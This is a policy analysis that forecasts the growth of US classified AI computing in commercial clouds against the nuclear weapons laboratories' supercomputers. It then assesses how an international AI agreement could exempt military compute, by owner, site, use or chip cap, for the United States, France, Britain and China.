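In November 2025, Amazon announced its plan for nearly 1.3 gigawatts of government capacity. It said it would spend "up to" $50 billion, but committed to no minimum and gave no completion date. Amazon planned to break ground in 2026, and there is little public evidence of what it has built since.

Amazon took about 14 years to open its six government regions, but the new data centers will expand those regions, which should be quicker than opening more.

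Microsoft, Google and Oracle also sell classified cloud computing, but they don't appear to have published comparable figures for government capacity. CoreWeave and Leidos have their own plan for classified sites. The total that companies intend to build is therefore probably larger than Amazon's figure.

### What the weapons laboratories have ordered

Los Alamos National Laboratory has two large machines on order, Mission and Vision, and only Mission would add to the classified total. The laboratory says Mission will run "exclusively in the classified space" from 2027 and replace an older machine called Crossroads. Vision is the successor to Venado, but HPE describes Vision's work as unclassified. NNSA expects full deployment of the two machines in 2027 and 2028, so Vision will probably be the later one.

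It is hard to tell how much AI computing Mission will provide. HPE promises four times the performance of the previous system, but that system uses general-purpose processors, and the figure may refer to simulation. Williams, in *Nothing personal*, described the goal for the machine as faster, more efficient simulation with better memory performance, rather than raw power. NVIDIA says Mission will combine GPUs with 2,300 standalone general-purpose processors, and also mentions a third new Los Alamos machine, Veritas.

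Mission and Vision are part of a $370 million investment by the Department of Energy. Amazon's plan would cost about $38 million per megawatt, including buildings, and El Capitan cost about $17 million. At those rates, $370 million would pay for roughly 10 to 20 megawatts across both machines. Their newer chips will do more work per watt than El Capitan's, but so will Amazon's.

Livermore's next large system is not due until about 2030, and the plans may still change. Even if El Capitan and its two smaller related systems were the only machines using power in the 85-megawatt hall, Livermore could add only about 45 megawatts without building new power lines or retiring old machines.

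### A growing weapons budget, but not for computers

NNSA requested $32.8 billion for fiscal year 2027, 29% more than Congress provided for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The part for nuclear weapons would grow by 35%, to $27.4 billion.

Livermore's computers would get none of that increase. Department of Energy tables show that Livermore's share of Advanced Simulation and Computing, the program that pays for El Capitan, fell from $297 million in 2025 to $238 million in 2026, with $233 million requested for 2027. Over the same two years, Livermore's total for weapons research and engineering would rise by 16%. The most likely explanation is that the government has finished paying for most of El Capitan. These figures cover only Livermore, and Los Alamos may be getting more while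 it installs Mission.

AI spending follows a similar pattern. The weapons account apparently had $118 million for AI in 2025 and $220 million in 2026, and NNSA requested $162 million for 2027, according to the Department of Energy. A 2025 tax law separately gave NNSA $115 million to speed up its national security work with AI. These sums are substantial for software and research, but they would buy few chips by Amazon's standards. If Amazon took ten years to spend its $50 billion, it would still spend about 21 times as much each year as NNSA requested for Livermore's computing program.

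Congress can also change the amounts requested for NNSA, either in the yearly defense bill that authorizes the agency's programs or in the separate energy and water bill that funds them.

A forecast based only on NNSA's budget could miss growth that other departments finance, because that budget doesn't cover everything Livermore buys. For example, the Defense Department plans to pay for the Digital Biosecurity Forge, a high-performance computing environment that it is developing with Livermore. According to Skinner, writing for the US research policy group SSTI, the project starts with $30 million in 2026 and could grow to $150 million in 2027. The 2027 figure is almost two-thirds of what NNSA requested for Livermore's part of NNSA's computing program.

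### Companies already own most AI computing

Companies owned 40% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2019 and 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The capacity of public-sector clusters, including those of universities, grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, compared with 2.7 for companies. If those rates continued through 2026, the company share would now be about 86% and would pass 90% in 2027.

Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* lists El Capitan as the largest known public-sector AI supercomputer in May 2025. Although El Capitan was only a few months old, it had less than a quarter of the performance of xAI's Colossus.

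The weapons laboratories' record fits the slower rate. El Capitan is about 22 times as fast as Sierra and started classified work roughly seven years after it. Speed therefore grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year, measured in the arithmetic that simulations use. The growth comes in large steps, with years of little change between them.

Epoch AI's figures support the forecast for classified clouds only indirectly. They sort computing by who owns the chips, so an intelligence agency's work in an Amazon region would count as private. Most of the private growth comes from companies training AI and selling it to the public, and it would continue even if intelligence agencies rented no more chips. But a company that already buys chips by the hundred thousand can expand a classified region by redirecting a small part of its orders, while a weapons laboratory has to start a new procurement.

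### Why agencies rent

New AI chips now come out faster than the government replaces its supercomputers. A new generation arrives every year or two, so a machine that runs for seven years, as Sierra did, is at least three generations behind by the end of its service. A cloud company can buy each generation as it appears and use the older chips for less demanding customers.

Los Alamos reduces the delay by choosing chips before they go on sale and by helping to design them. It announced the Mission supercomputer in October 2025, while Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform was still in development, and expected the first test server in summer 2026, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026). Mission should therefore start out fairly modern, but Los Alamos will probably keep it for years.

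Another reason to rent is that the newest models are easier to deploy in a cloud region than at a weapons laboratory. OpenAI's terms allow only cloud deployment, so the Defense Department has to pay for cloud capacity to use the company's models, no matter how many supercomputers it owns.

The companies also have an advantage in getting electricity, because they can spread new data centers over many sites, whereas Los Alamos faces local opposition to its planned power line. Several agencies can share a cloud region's cleared operators instead of each needing its own team. The shortage of cleared staff could still slow the companies, since money doesn't shorten a background investigation much.

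### Why the laboratories will keep buying

The government's strongest reason to own supercomputers is that it must certify warheads without test explosions. The laboratories report to the president and Congress every year on the condition of the stockpile, and the Department of Energy plans to run seven warhead modernization programs at once. Both kinds of work depend on computer codes that the Advanced Simulation and Computing program maintains.

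A cloud company could build a machine with the fast links and 64-bit arithmetic that these codes need, but it would have few other customers for it. The laboratories also spend years checking that a code produces reliable results on a particular computer design, so changing hardware often is expensive.

Certification will therefore keep the laboratories buying new machines, but it probably won't make them buy much faster. The number of warhead programs changes slowly, while an office that finds AI agents useful can go from running a few to running thousands within a year. The strongest reason to expect the laboratories to buy faster is that agents could increase the demand for simulation by setting up runs that scientists would never have had time to prepare.

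Secrecy is a weaker reason to keep work on government-owned supercomputers than it used to be, because NNSA's cloud with Amazon can now hold nuclear weapons data. The most sensitive design work may still stay on government machines for a long time.

Control over the supplier matters more since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A government that owns its chips and runs an open-weight model doesn't have to negotiate with anyone about what the model may do. But the Pentagon responded mainly by signing agreements with more companies, so it seems to prefer having several suppliers to being independent of them all.

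### The Genesis Mission expands both

An order by President Trump created the Genesis Mission, an AI science program that the Department of Energy leads. The order calls for a platform that combines the laboratories' supercomputers with "secure cloud-based AI computing environments", according to Lockwood. The platform is supposed to be able to train large models.

The Genesis Mission has grown quickly. In July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) put federal commitments at more than $5 billion and participating agencies at more than 15. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, reports that the Department of Energy chose 278 projects for the first awards, and that one of the program's national challenges is to design weapons systems faster. Most of the other challenges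 concern civilian subjects such as chronic disease and the power grid.

Companies are contributing as well. In July, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in support from partners, including computing credits, AI models and cloud infrastructure. In October, 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission, according to Wilkinson (2026). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google were also among the 11.

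A credit lets a researcher use a company's service without paying, up to a set value. If the whole $2.4 billion were computing time at $2 per hour for an H100, it would run about 137,000 H100s for a year, three times the number of chips in El Capitan. The real amount of computing is smaller, because some of the pledge is software and the companies may value their services at list price. Microsoft's earlier contribution included $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years, enough at the same price to run only about 760 H100s for that period.

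The credits will mostly pay for open research, so they add little to classified computing directly, but their longer-term effect could be larger. Scientists who build their work around a company's cloud will want to keep using it when the credits run out, and the agencies would then have to pay. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists as partners Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which all sell or plan to sell classified computing.

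The government is also buying its own Genesis machines, but mainly outside the weapons laboratories. The U.S. government's 2027 budget proposal includes $1.2 billion for AI to support seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, two laboratories that do mostly open science. Government-owned AI computing could therefore grow quickly overall but slowly at the weapons laboratories.

### Mixed arrangements

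In some new projects, a company puts its equipment on government land or spends its money on a laboratory's machine. The most sensible way to classify these projects is by who owns the chips and decides what runs on them, which matters more than who owns the land.

The largest example is the AI data center planned for Savannah River, in South Carolina. In July, NNSA chose Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt site, with about 2 gigawatts of power plants beside it that would run on natural gas at first and nuclear energy later (NNSA, 2026). Under NNSA's request for proposals, the leaseholder would finance, own and operate the data center, so it would count as commercial even though it would stand on a weapons site. NNSA's announcement does not reserve any computing for weapons work, so the data center would not count as classified unless the government accredited part of it for secret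 data.

One gigawatt at Savannah River would be nearly 12 times the power of Livermore's hall. NNSA has identified ten tracts there, totaling 3,103 acres, according to World Nuclear News' *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River*. The government has also invited companies to build on federal land at Oak Ridge and in Idaho. A company's data center on a leased part of a military base would count the same way.

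Three supercomputers at open-science laboratories are harder to categorize. A Department of Energy timeline (2026) lists Lux as a partnership with AMD, and Equinox and Solstice as partnerships with Nvidia and Oracle's cloud business. If a company keeps the chips and sells or shares time on them, the machine is closer to a commercial cloud. If the laboratory ends up owning the chips, the machine is an ordinary government supercomputer that a company helped pay for. None of the three is at a weapons laboratory, so for now they don't affect the comparison of classified sites.

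| Project | Size or budget | Timing | Owner's side | Classified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's expansion | Nearly 1.3 gigawatts, up to $50 billion | Construction from 2026 | Company | Partly, share unknown |
| Mission | Part of $370 million | 2027 | Government | Yes |
| Vision | Part of the same $370 million | Probably 2028 | Government | No |
| Livermore's next system | Up to about 45 megawatts of spare power | About 2030 | Government | Probably in part |
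| Digital Biosecurity Forge | $30 million, then $150 million | 2026 and 2027 | Probably government | Unknown |
| Savannah River data center | 1 gigawatt | Lease under negotiation in July 2026 | Company | Not as announced |

### Reasons to doubt the forecast

Companies announce far more capacity than they have built. Even a favored project, such as the one at Savannah River, can move slowly. The Department of Energy listed possible sites in April 2025 and selected four in July. NNSA (2025) asked for proposals in September, with a December deadline, and took until July 2026 to pick a company to negotiate with. After 15 months of work, there was still no lease. Amazon has more experience and presumably its own land, but it could shrink its plan if the AI business weakened or if agencies bought less than it hoped.

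Mission, by contrast, is a firm order with a named builder, and its schedule has been fairly stable. Williams reported an earlier plan to deliver it in late 2026 and finish testing by the third quarter of 2027, which fits Los Alamos's current date. The laboratories' growth is smaller than Amazon's but more certain.

For the laboratories to add more classified computing than Amazon, Amazon would have to build little of its plan or make little of it classified. Suppose Livermore filled all 45 megawatts of its spare power with new classified machines by 2030, and Mission used 20 megawatts, the top of the estimate for both Los Alamos machines. The laboratories would then add 65 megawatts, or 5% of Amazon's plan. Amazon would match them if it built half of the plan and made a tenth of that half classified.

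Amazon could fall short of that, because GovCloud serves many more agencies than the classified regions and unclassified work may take nearly all the new chips. But four of Amazon's six government regions are classified, and the announcement gives satellite images and threat detection as examples of the work Amazon expects. A classified share below 10% would be surprising, though the public can't rule it out.

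Besides the laboratories, intelligence agencies have their own classified data centers, and their budgets and chip orders are secret. If one of them were building a large AI cluster for itself, the comparison with commercial clouds could change without any public sign.

A supplier can lose access for political reasons, as Anthropic did. Dropping Amazon would be much harder, because the government would have to move its data and software as well as change models. The work would probably go to Microsoft, Google or Oracle, so the classified cloud as a whole would keep growing. A policy that hurt every company at once, such as a rule that secret AI work must run on government-owned chips, would weaken the forecast more, but the administration's recent decisions have gone in the opposite direction.

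### The likeliest outcome

There is about an 85% chance that company-owned classified clouds will add more AI computing, measured in H100-equivalents, than the weapons laboratories' classified supercomputers by the end of 2030. Most of the remaining 15% is the chance that Amazon sharply cuts its planned capacity or uses nearly all of it for GovCloud.

Confidence in the forecast is lower, perhaps 70%, if the comparison includes every classified computer the government owns, because the intelligence agencies' own purchases are unknown. A large secret purchase by one of those agencies is more likely to make the forecast wrong than anything the weapons laboratories have announced.

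## Would the same exemption rule work for the United States, China and others?

A rule that exempted only government-owned computers would favor states whose militaries own most of their AI computing, such as France, over those that increasingly rent it, such as the United States and Britain. A cap on the number of exempt chips would treat states more evenly. But the parties would have to count chips inside secret sites and agree on how much computing each type of chip provides.

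Negotiators could define exempt compute by its owner, location, amount or use. The table shows how each rule would affect the two kinds of American site.

| Exempt by | Weapons laboratory machine | Classified cloud region |
|---|---|---|
| Owner (government machines only) | Exempt | Monitored, unless the government buys the chips |
| Place (listed sites) | Exempt, with everything else inside the boundary | Exempt if the state lists the buildings |
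| Quantity (a capped number of chips anywhere) | Exempt while the cap has room | Exempt while the cap has room, in competition with the laboratories |
| Use (certain tasks) | Simulations exempt, large AI training runs monitored | Varies from job to job |

An agreement could also combine rules, as the chemical weapons treaty does with its single small-scale facility, which limits both place and quantity.

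### Exempting by owner

An owner rule would suit France. In October 2024 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces (2024) announced that it had ordered a classified AI supercomputer, Asgard, from HPE and the French telecoms company Orange. Asgard is at Mont-Valérien, a military site just outside Paris. It has no internet connection, and only French citizens with security clearances may maintain it. The ministry described it as Europe's largest classified AI supercomputer but gave no chip count. France inaugurated it in September 2025, according to the OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025).

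The nuclear weapons division of France's atomic energy commission has a separate supercomputer, EXA1, for simulation and AI (Digitalisation World's *CEA and Eviden launch Phase 2 of the EXA1 Supercomputer Program*). A rule based on ownership would presumably exempt both French machines, while the United States would have to open Amazon's classified regions to monitoring. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard new defense* also contrasts France's single state-run machine with a more distributed, "more cloud heavy" American approach.

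French military AI involves private companies even when the state owns the computers. In December 2025 the ministry notified Mistral, a French AI developer, of a three-year framework agreement for its technology, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. A rule based on who owns the computer would exempt Mistral's models if they run on Asgard, but not an OpenAI model doing the same work in an Amazon cloud region.

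The French state also owns a supercomputer maker. While the ministry was choosing a supplier for Asgard, a member of parliament objected that a mostly American bid might beat one from the French company Atos and harm French sovereignty (Assemblée nationale's *Audition du ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2024)). The government has since renationalized Bull, Atos's former supercomputer business (Kelly's *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* (2026)). If Bull built Asgard's successor, inspectors who compared the declared chip count with the seller's records would be relying on the French state for both.

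The rule would work less well for Britain than for France. The defence ministry owns the sites of AWE, Britain's nuclear weapons establishment. A consortium of Lockheed Martin, Jacobs and Serco used to run them, according to RUSI's *No Go for GOCO*. In July 2021 the ministry also took full ownership of the operating company, according to ONR, the British nuclear regulator. A rule based on ownership would need to specify whether it meant the owner of the chips, the land or the operator, since these owners can differ and can change while the work stays the same.

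AWE's computers would clearly qualify today, but the exemption might be of little use for AI. AWE's best-documented supercomputer, Vulcan, announced in 2019, was designed for just over 7 petaflops (HPCwire, *U.K.'s AWE selects Cray Shasta with AMD CPUs to support security*, 2019). It uses AMD's Epyc chips, general-purpose processors (Data Center Dynamics). AWE may have bought newer machines without announcing them. Its *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) mentions numerous AI projects in product development and business operations.

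The British military is turning to Google for AI. In September 2025 the defence ministry awarded the company a £400 million contract for a secure cloud, and Google is hiring a dedicated British team to manage the technology, according to *MOD awards Google Cloud £400 million cloud contract* (Horton, 2025). Google Cloud (2025) says the system is air-gapped, keeps the ministry's data in Britain under its "direct control", and will include Google's AI tools. The ministry could control its data without owning the chips. If Google owns them, an exemption based on ownership would cover Vulcan but leave the Google cloud, which matters more for AI, subject to monitoring.

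Australia has no nuclear weapons laboratory to exempt. Its defence department signed a multi-year agreement with Google for an air-gapped cloud (Australian Department of Defence, 2025).

The rule would be hardest to apply in China, because the line between government and commercial computing is less clear there. China's national supercomputing centers belong to the state but also serve universities and companies. The National University of Defense Technology, a military university, built the Tianhe-2 supercomputer at the national center in Guangzhou. In 2015 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the university and three of the centers, saying it believed their Tianhe machines were used in "nuclear explosive activities". It restricted exports to four more centers in 2021. These restrictions reflect US suspicions and don't establish how much of the centers' computing was military.

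Ownership of Chinese clouds varies too. China Telecom, which runs a large commercial cloud, is state-owned. Alibaba is a private-sector company whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and Huawei describes itself as owned by its employees. A 2017 law requires all Chinese organizations, whether state-owned or private, to assist state intelligence work.

Units of the Chinese military have also invited bids for systems that use models from DeepSeek, a private company. A tender doesn't show where a model will run or on how many chips. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so the military could run them on its own machines without the company's help. There is little good public evidence of how China divides its classified AI work between state machines and commercial clouds, so it is uncertain how much China would gain from an owner rule. But China would have more freedom than the United States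 to decide which computers counted as the government's.

If the agreement exempted only government-owned chips, the United States could buy the chips in Amazon's classified regions and pay Amazon to run them. It already separates ownership from operation at Los Alamos, which the contractor Triad National Security manages for NNSA (Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Mission Newsletter* (2026)). The chips would become exempt without moving or doing different work. An ownership rule would therefore do little to limit exempt compute in any state that could afford to buy the chips.

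### Exempting by place

A rule that exempts computing by location avoids disputes over who owns the computers, because a state only has to list its sites. It could list a cloud region as easily as a laboratory, although it would have to reveal the region's address. Such a rule suits Asgard well, because France has put a large part of its classified AI computing in one place.

An exemption for a place covers everyone who works there, which is a problem at Asgard as it is at Livermore. The French ministry makes Asgard available to defence companies as well as the armed forces. C4ISRNET's *France preps Europe's fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI* (2024) reports that, before the purchase, the defence minister said France would also share the machine's capacity with civilian uses, following a model that its atomic energy commission used in the 1960s. If Asgard were exempt, a private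 company could train a model there that it would have to report if it used its own data center.

States with large government sites would gain the most from a rule that exempts listed sites, because they could add buildings without listing a new site. Unless the agreement also limited the chips or power at each site, a state could list a modest laboratory and later add a gigawatt data center, like the one planned at Savannah River, on the same grounds.

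### Exempting by use

A rule based on use seems the fairest, because it applies to a task regardless of who owns the computer. One version would exempt running finished models but require monitoring of all large training runs. Most work in a cloud region that serves analysts could then be exempt. A weapons laboratory would need a separate exemption for simulation, and inspectors would have to distinguish simulation from AI training on the same chips.

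This version would favor states with strong commercial AI developers. OpenAI or Google can train a model in a monitored data center and deliver the finished weights to the American military. France has Mistral, but its defence ministry bought Asgard partly to train and specialize models itself. Army Recognition describes training on radar, acoustic and video recordings that the military can't put in a public cloud. Bertrand Rondepierre, the director of France's defence AI agency, told parliament that the ministry's data is confidential and can't circulate freely (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025). France would have to accept monitoring of Asgard or stop some of the work it bought the machine for.

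Negotiators could also exempt small training runs on secret data, but inspectors would then need to know the size of each run. A rule based on use depends completely on this kind of check, which is the hardest to make at a secret site. The list of exempt purposes could also grow. Rondepierre told parliament that France needs its own capacity for AI related to nuclear deterrence. That is a reasonable aim, but a government could also use "related to nuclear deterrence" to describe a general-purpose model that helps weapons designers write code.

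### A cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents per state

A quantity rule would let each state choose which computers to exempt. Under a cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents per state, for example, the United States could exempt El Capitan (45,056) and Venado (2,560), which total 47,616 and would leave room for another 2,384.

Published figures for El Capitan range from 44,544 to 46,080 chips, so the cap could have room for 1,360 to 2,896 more. Tuolumne and the planned Vision machine would not count toward the cap, because their work is unclassified and inspectors could monitor them.

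Mission, due in 2027, would probably push the total over the cap. If it gets half of the 10 to 20 megawatts that the two new Los Alamos machines might use, and each kilowatt supports one H100-equivalent, it would add 5,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents, bringing the American total to between about 52,600 and 57,600. Mission's newer chips could make the true figure higher. Moving Venado under monitoring would free 2,560, slightly too little to get back under the cap even in the lower case. Retiring the older Crossroads, which has only general-purpose processors, would free almost nothing.

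Classified clouds would be much harder to fit under the cap. If a tenth of Amazon's planned government capacity were classified, that tenth would amount to 130,000 H100-equivalents. The table excludes Mission and shows three ways to use the cap.

| American choice | Exempt | Under monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories first | El Capitan, Venado and 2,384 in the cloud | 127,616 in the cloud |
| Cloud first | 50,000 in the cloud | El Capitan, Venado and 80,000 in the cloud |
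| Venado and the cloud | Venado and 47,440 in the cloud | El Capitan and 82,560 in the cloud |

Whichever facilities it exempted, the United States would have to put about 127,600 H100-equivalents, or 72% of the total, under monitoring. It would probably exempt the laboratories first, because the law limits sharing of nuclear weapons information. The intelligence agencies would then have to accept monitoring of about 98% of the new classified cloud capacity, or help Washington argue for a higher cap. Exempting everything in the table would take a cap of nearly 178,000 H100-equivalents. The cap would actually need to be higher, because the table leaves out Microsoft, Google, Oracle and the intelligence agencies' own data centers.

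Other states would face the same limit. France and Britain might be able to exempt all their present military AI computing under it and still have room to grow, but neither has published the chip counts needed to confirm that. China, like the United States, would have to choose which of its machines to exempt, but it would not have to prove which ones the government owned.

Equal caps would still favor alliances. The United States, Britain, France and Australia could together exempt 200,000 H100-equivalents, against China's 50,000. SC Media's *UK MoD strikes £400M cloud deal with Google* reports that the British cloud is meant partly for sharing information with the United States, so an ally could plausibly run some American work. China would probably demand a ban on lending exempt compute, or one cap for the whole alliance. A ban would be hard to enforce because an inspector outside a British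 data center could not tell whose work the chips were running.

The parties would also have to agree on how to convert different chips into H100-equivalents. If they disagreed by 10% about the performance of a Huawei AI chip, a Chinese site near the cap could be 5,000 H100-equivalents larger or smaller than declared. A rule that counted only AI accelerators would count China's LineShine supercomputer as zero, although at best it might do the work of about 5,500 H100s at 40% utilization. A sensible rule would count any large machine that can train a model at a useful speed, whether or not its chips are classed as AI accelerators.

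A cap of 50,000 chips is high for a treaty meant to prevent secret frontier training. At 40% utilization, that many chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 58 days, enough for six such runs a year. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the cap would have to fall to about 16,700 after one year and 5,600 after two to keep that ability out of reach. El Capitan would exceed the cap after the first year. States would find it hard to accept a cap that regularly forced them to open expensive machines to inspection or shut them down, but a fixed cap would allow more capable AI to be trained in secret each year.

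### Should an agreement exempt anything?

The case against any exemption is that it would shelter the AI work other states fear most, such as finding targets, breaking into networks and designing weapons, because that work would go to the exempt sites. These sites would also be good places to hide a frontier AI project, since they already have isolated networks and staff who could go to prison for disclosing classified work.

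Such an exemption would also undermine a main purpose of most proposed agreements. Scher and colleagues say that all parties will want assurance that nobody else is running secret AI projects, and providing it is a key aim of their draft treaty. Belfield likewise wants governments to know that no secret frontier training is happening. Inspecting every commercial data center gives little assurance if a secret project could be in a building that inspectors can't enter. A small cap on the exemption doesn't fully answer this objection, since a machine the size of Venado can run thousands of AI agents on a model trained elsewhere.

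Defenders of an exemption reply that the major powers would not sign without one. American law already restricts what inspectors may see at weapons sites. France lets only cleared citizens maintain its classified supercomputer, Asgard, and at least one member of parliament objected even to an American company building it. A government with those rules is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors examine what the machine is doing. Earlier treaties also made room for military secrets, though usually for secrets that would have been harder to use to violate the treaty.

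An agreement without the United States or China would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They accept that an agreement must accommodate both countries' strategic interests. Their draft does this partly by supporting the two countries' own efforts to check compliance, but not by exempting any site.

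Another way to persuade states to join is Belfield's proposal to make access to advanced chips depend on accepting international oversight. Britain, France and Australia rely on foreign AI chips, so they might accept monitoring at more of their sites in return for a steady supply. The offer would have much less effect on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips, or on China, which is developing its own.

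The reply is probably right about the United States and China, but it justifies only a small exemption. Their refusal to open a warhead simulation to inspectors does not justify exempting every computer that a spy agency rents. The amount of computing they could safely exempt depends on the limit that the agreement sets for everyone else. It would be about 8,000 H100-equivalents if training runs may not exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but only about 80 under the Scher draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. No major power would value an exemption that small, so the major powers would have to be persuaded to sign a treaty that strict without one.
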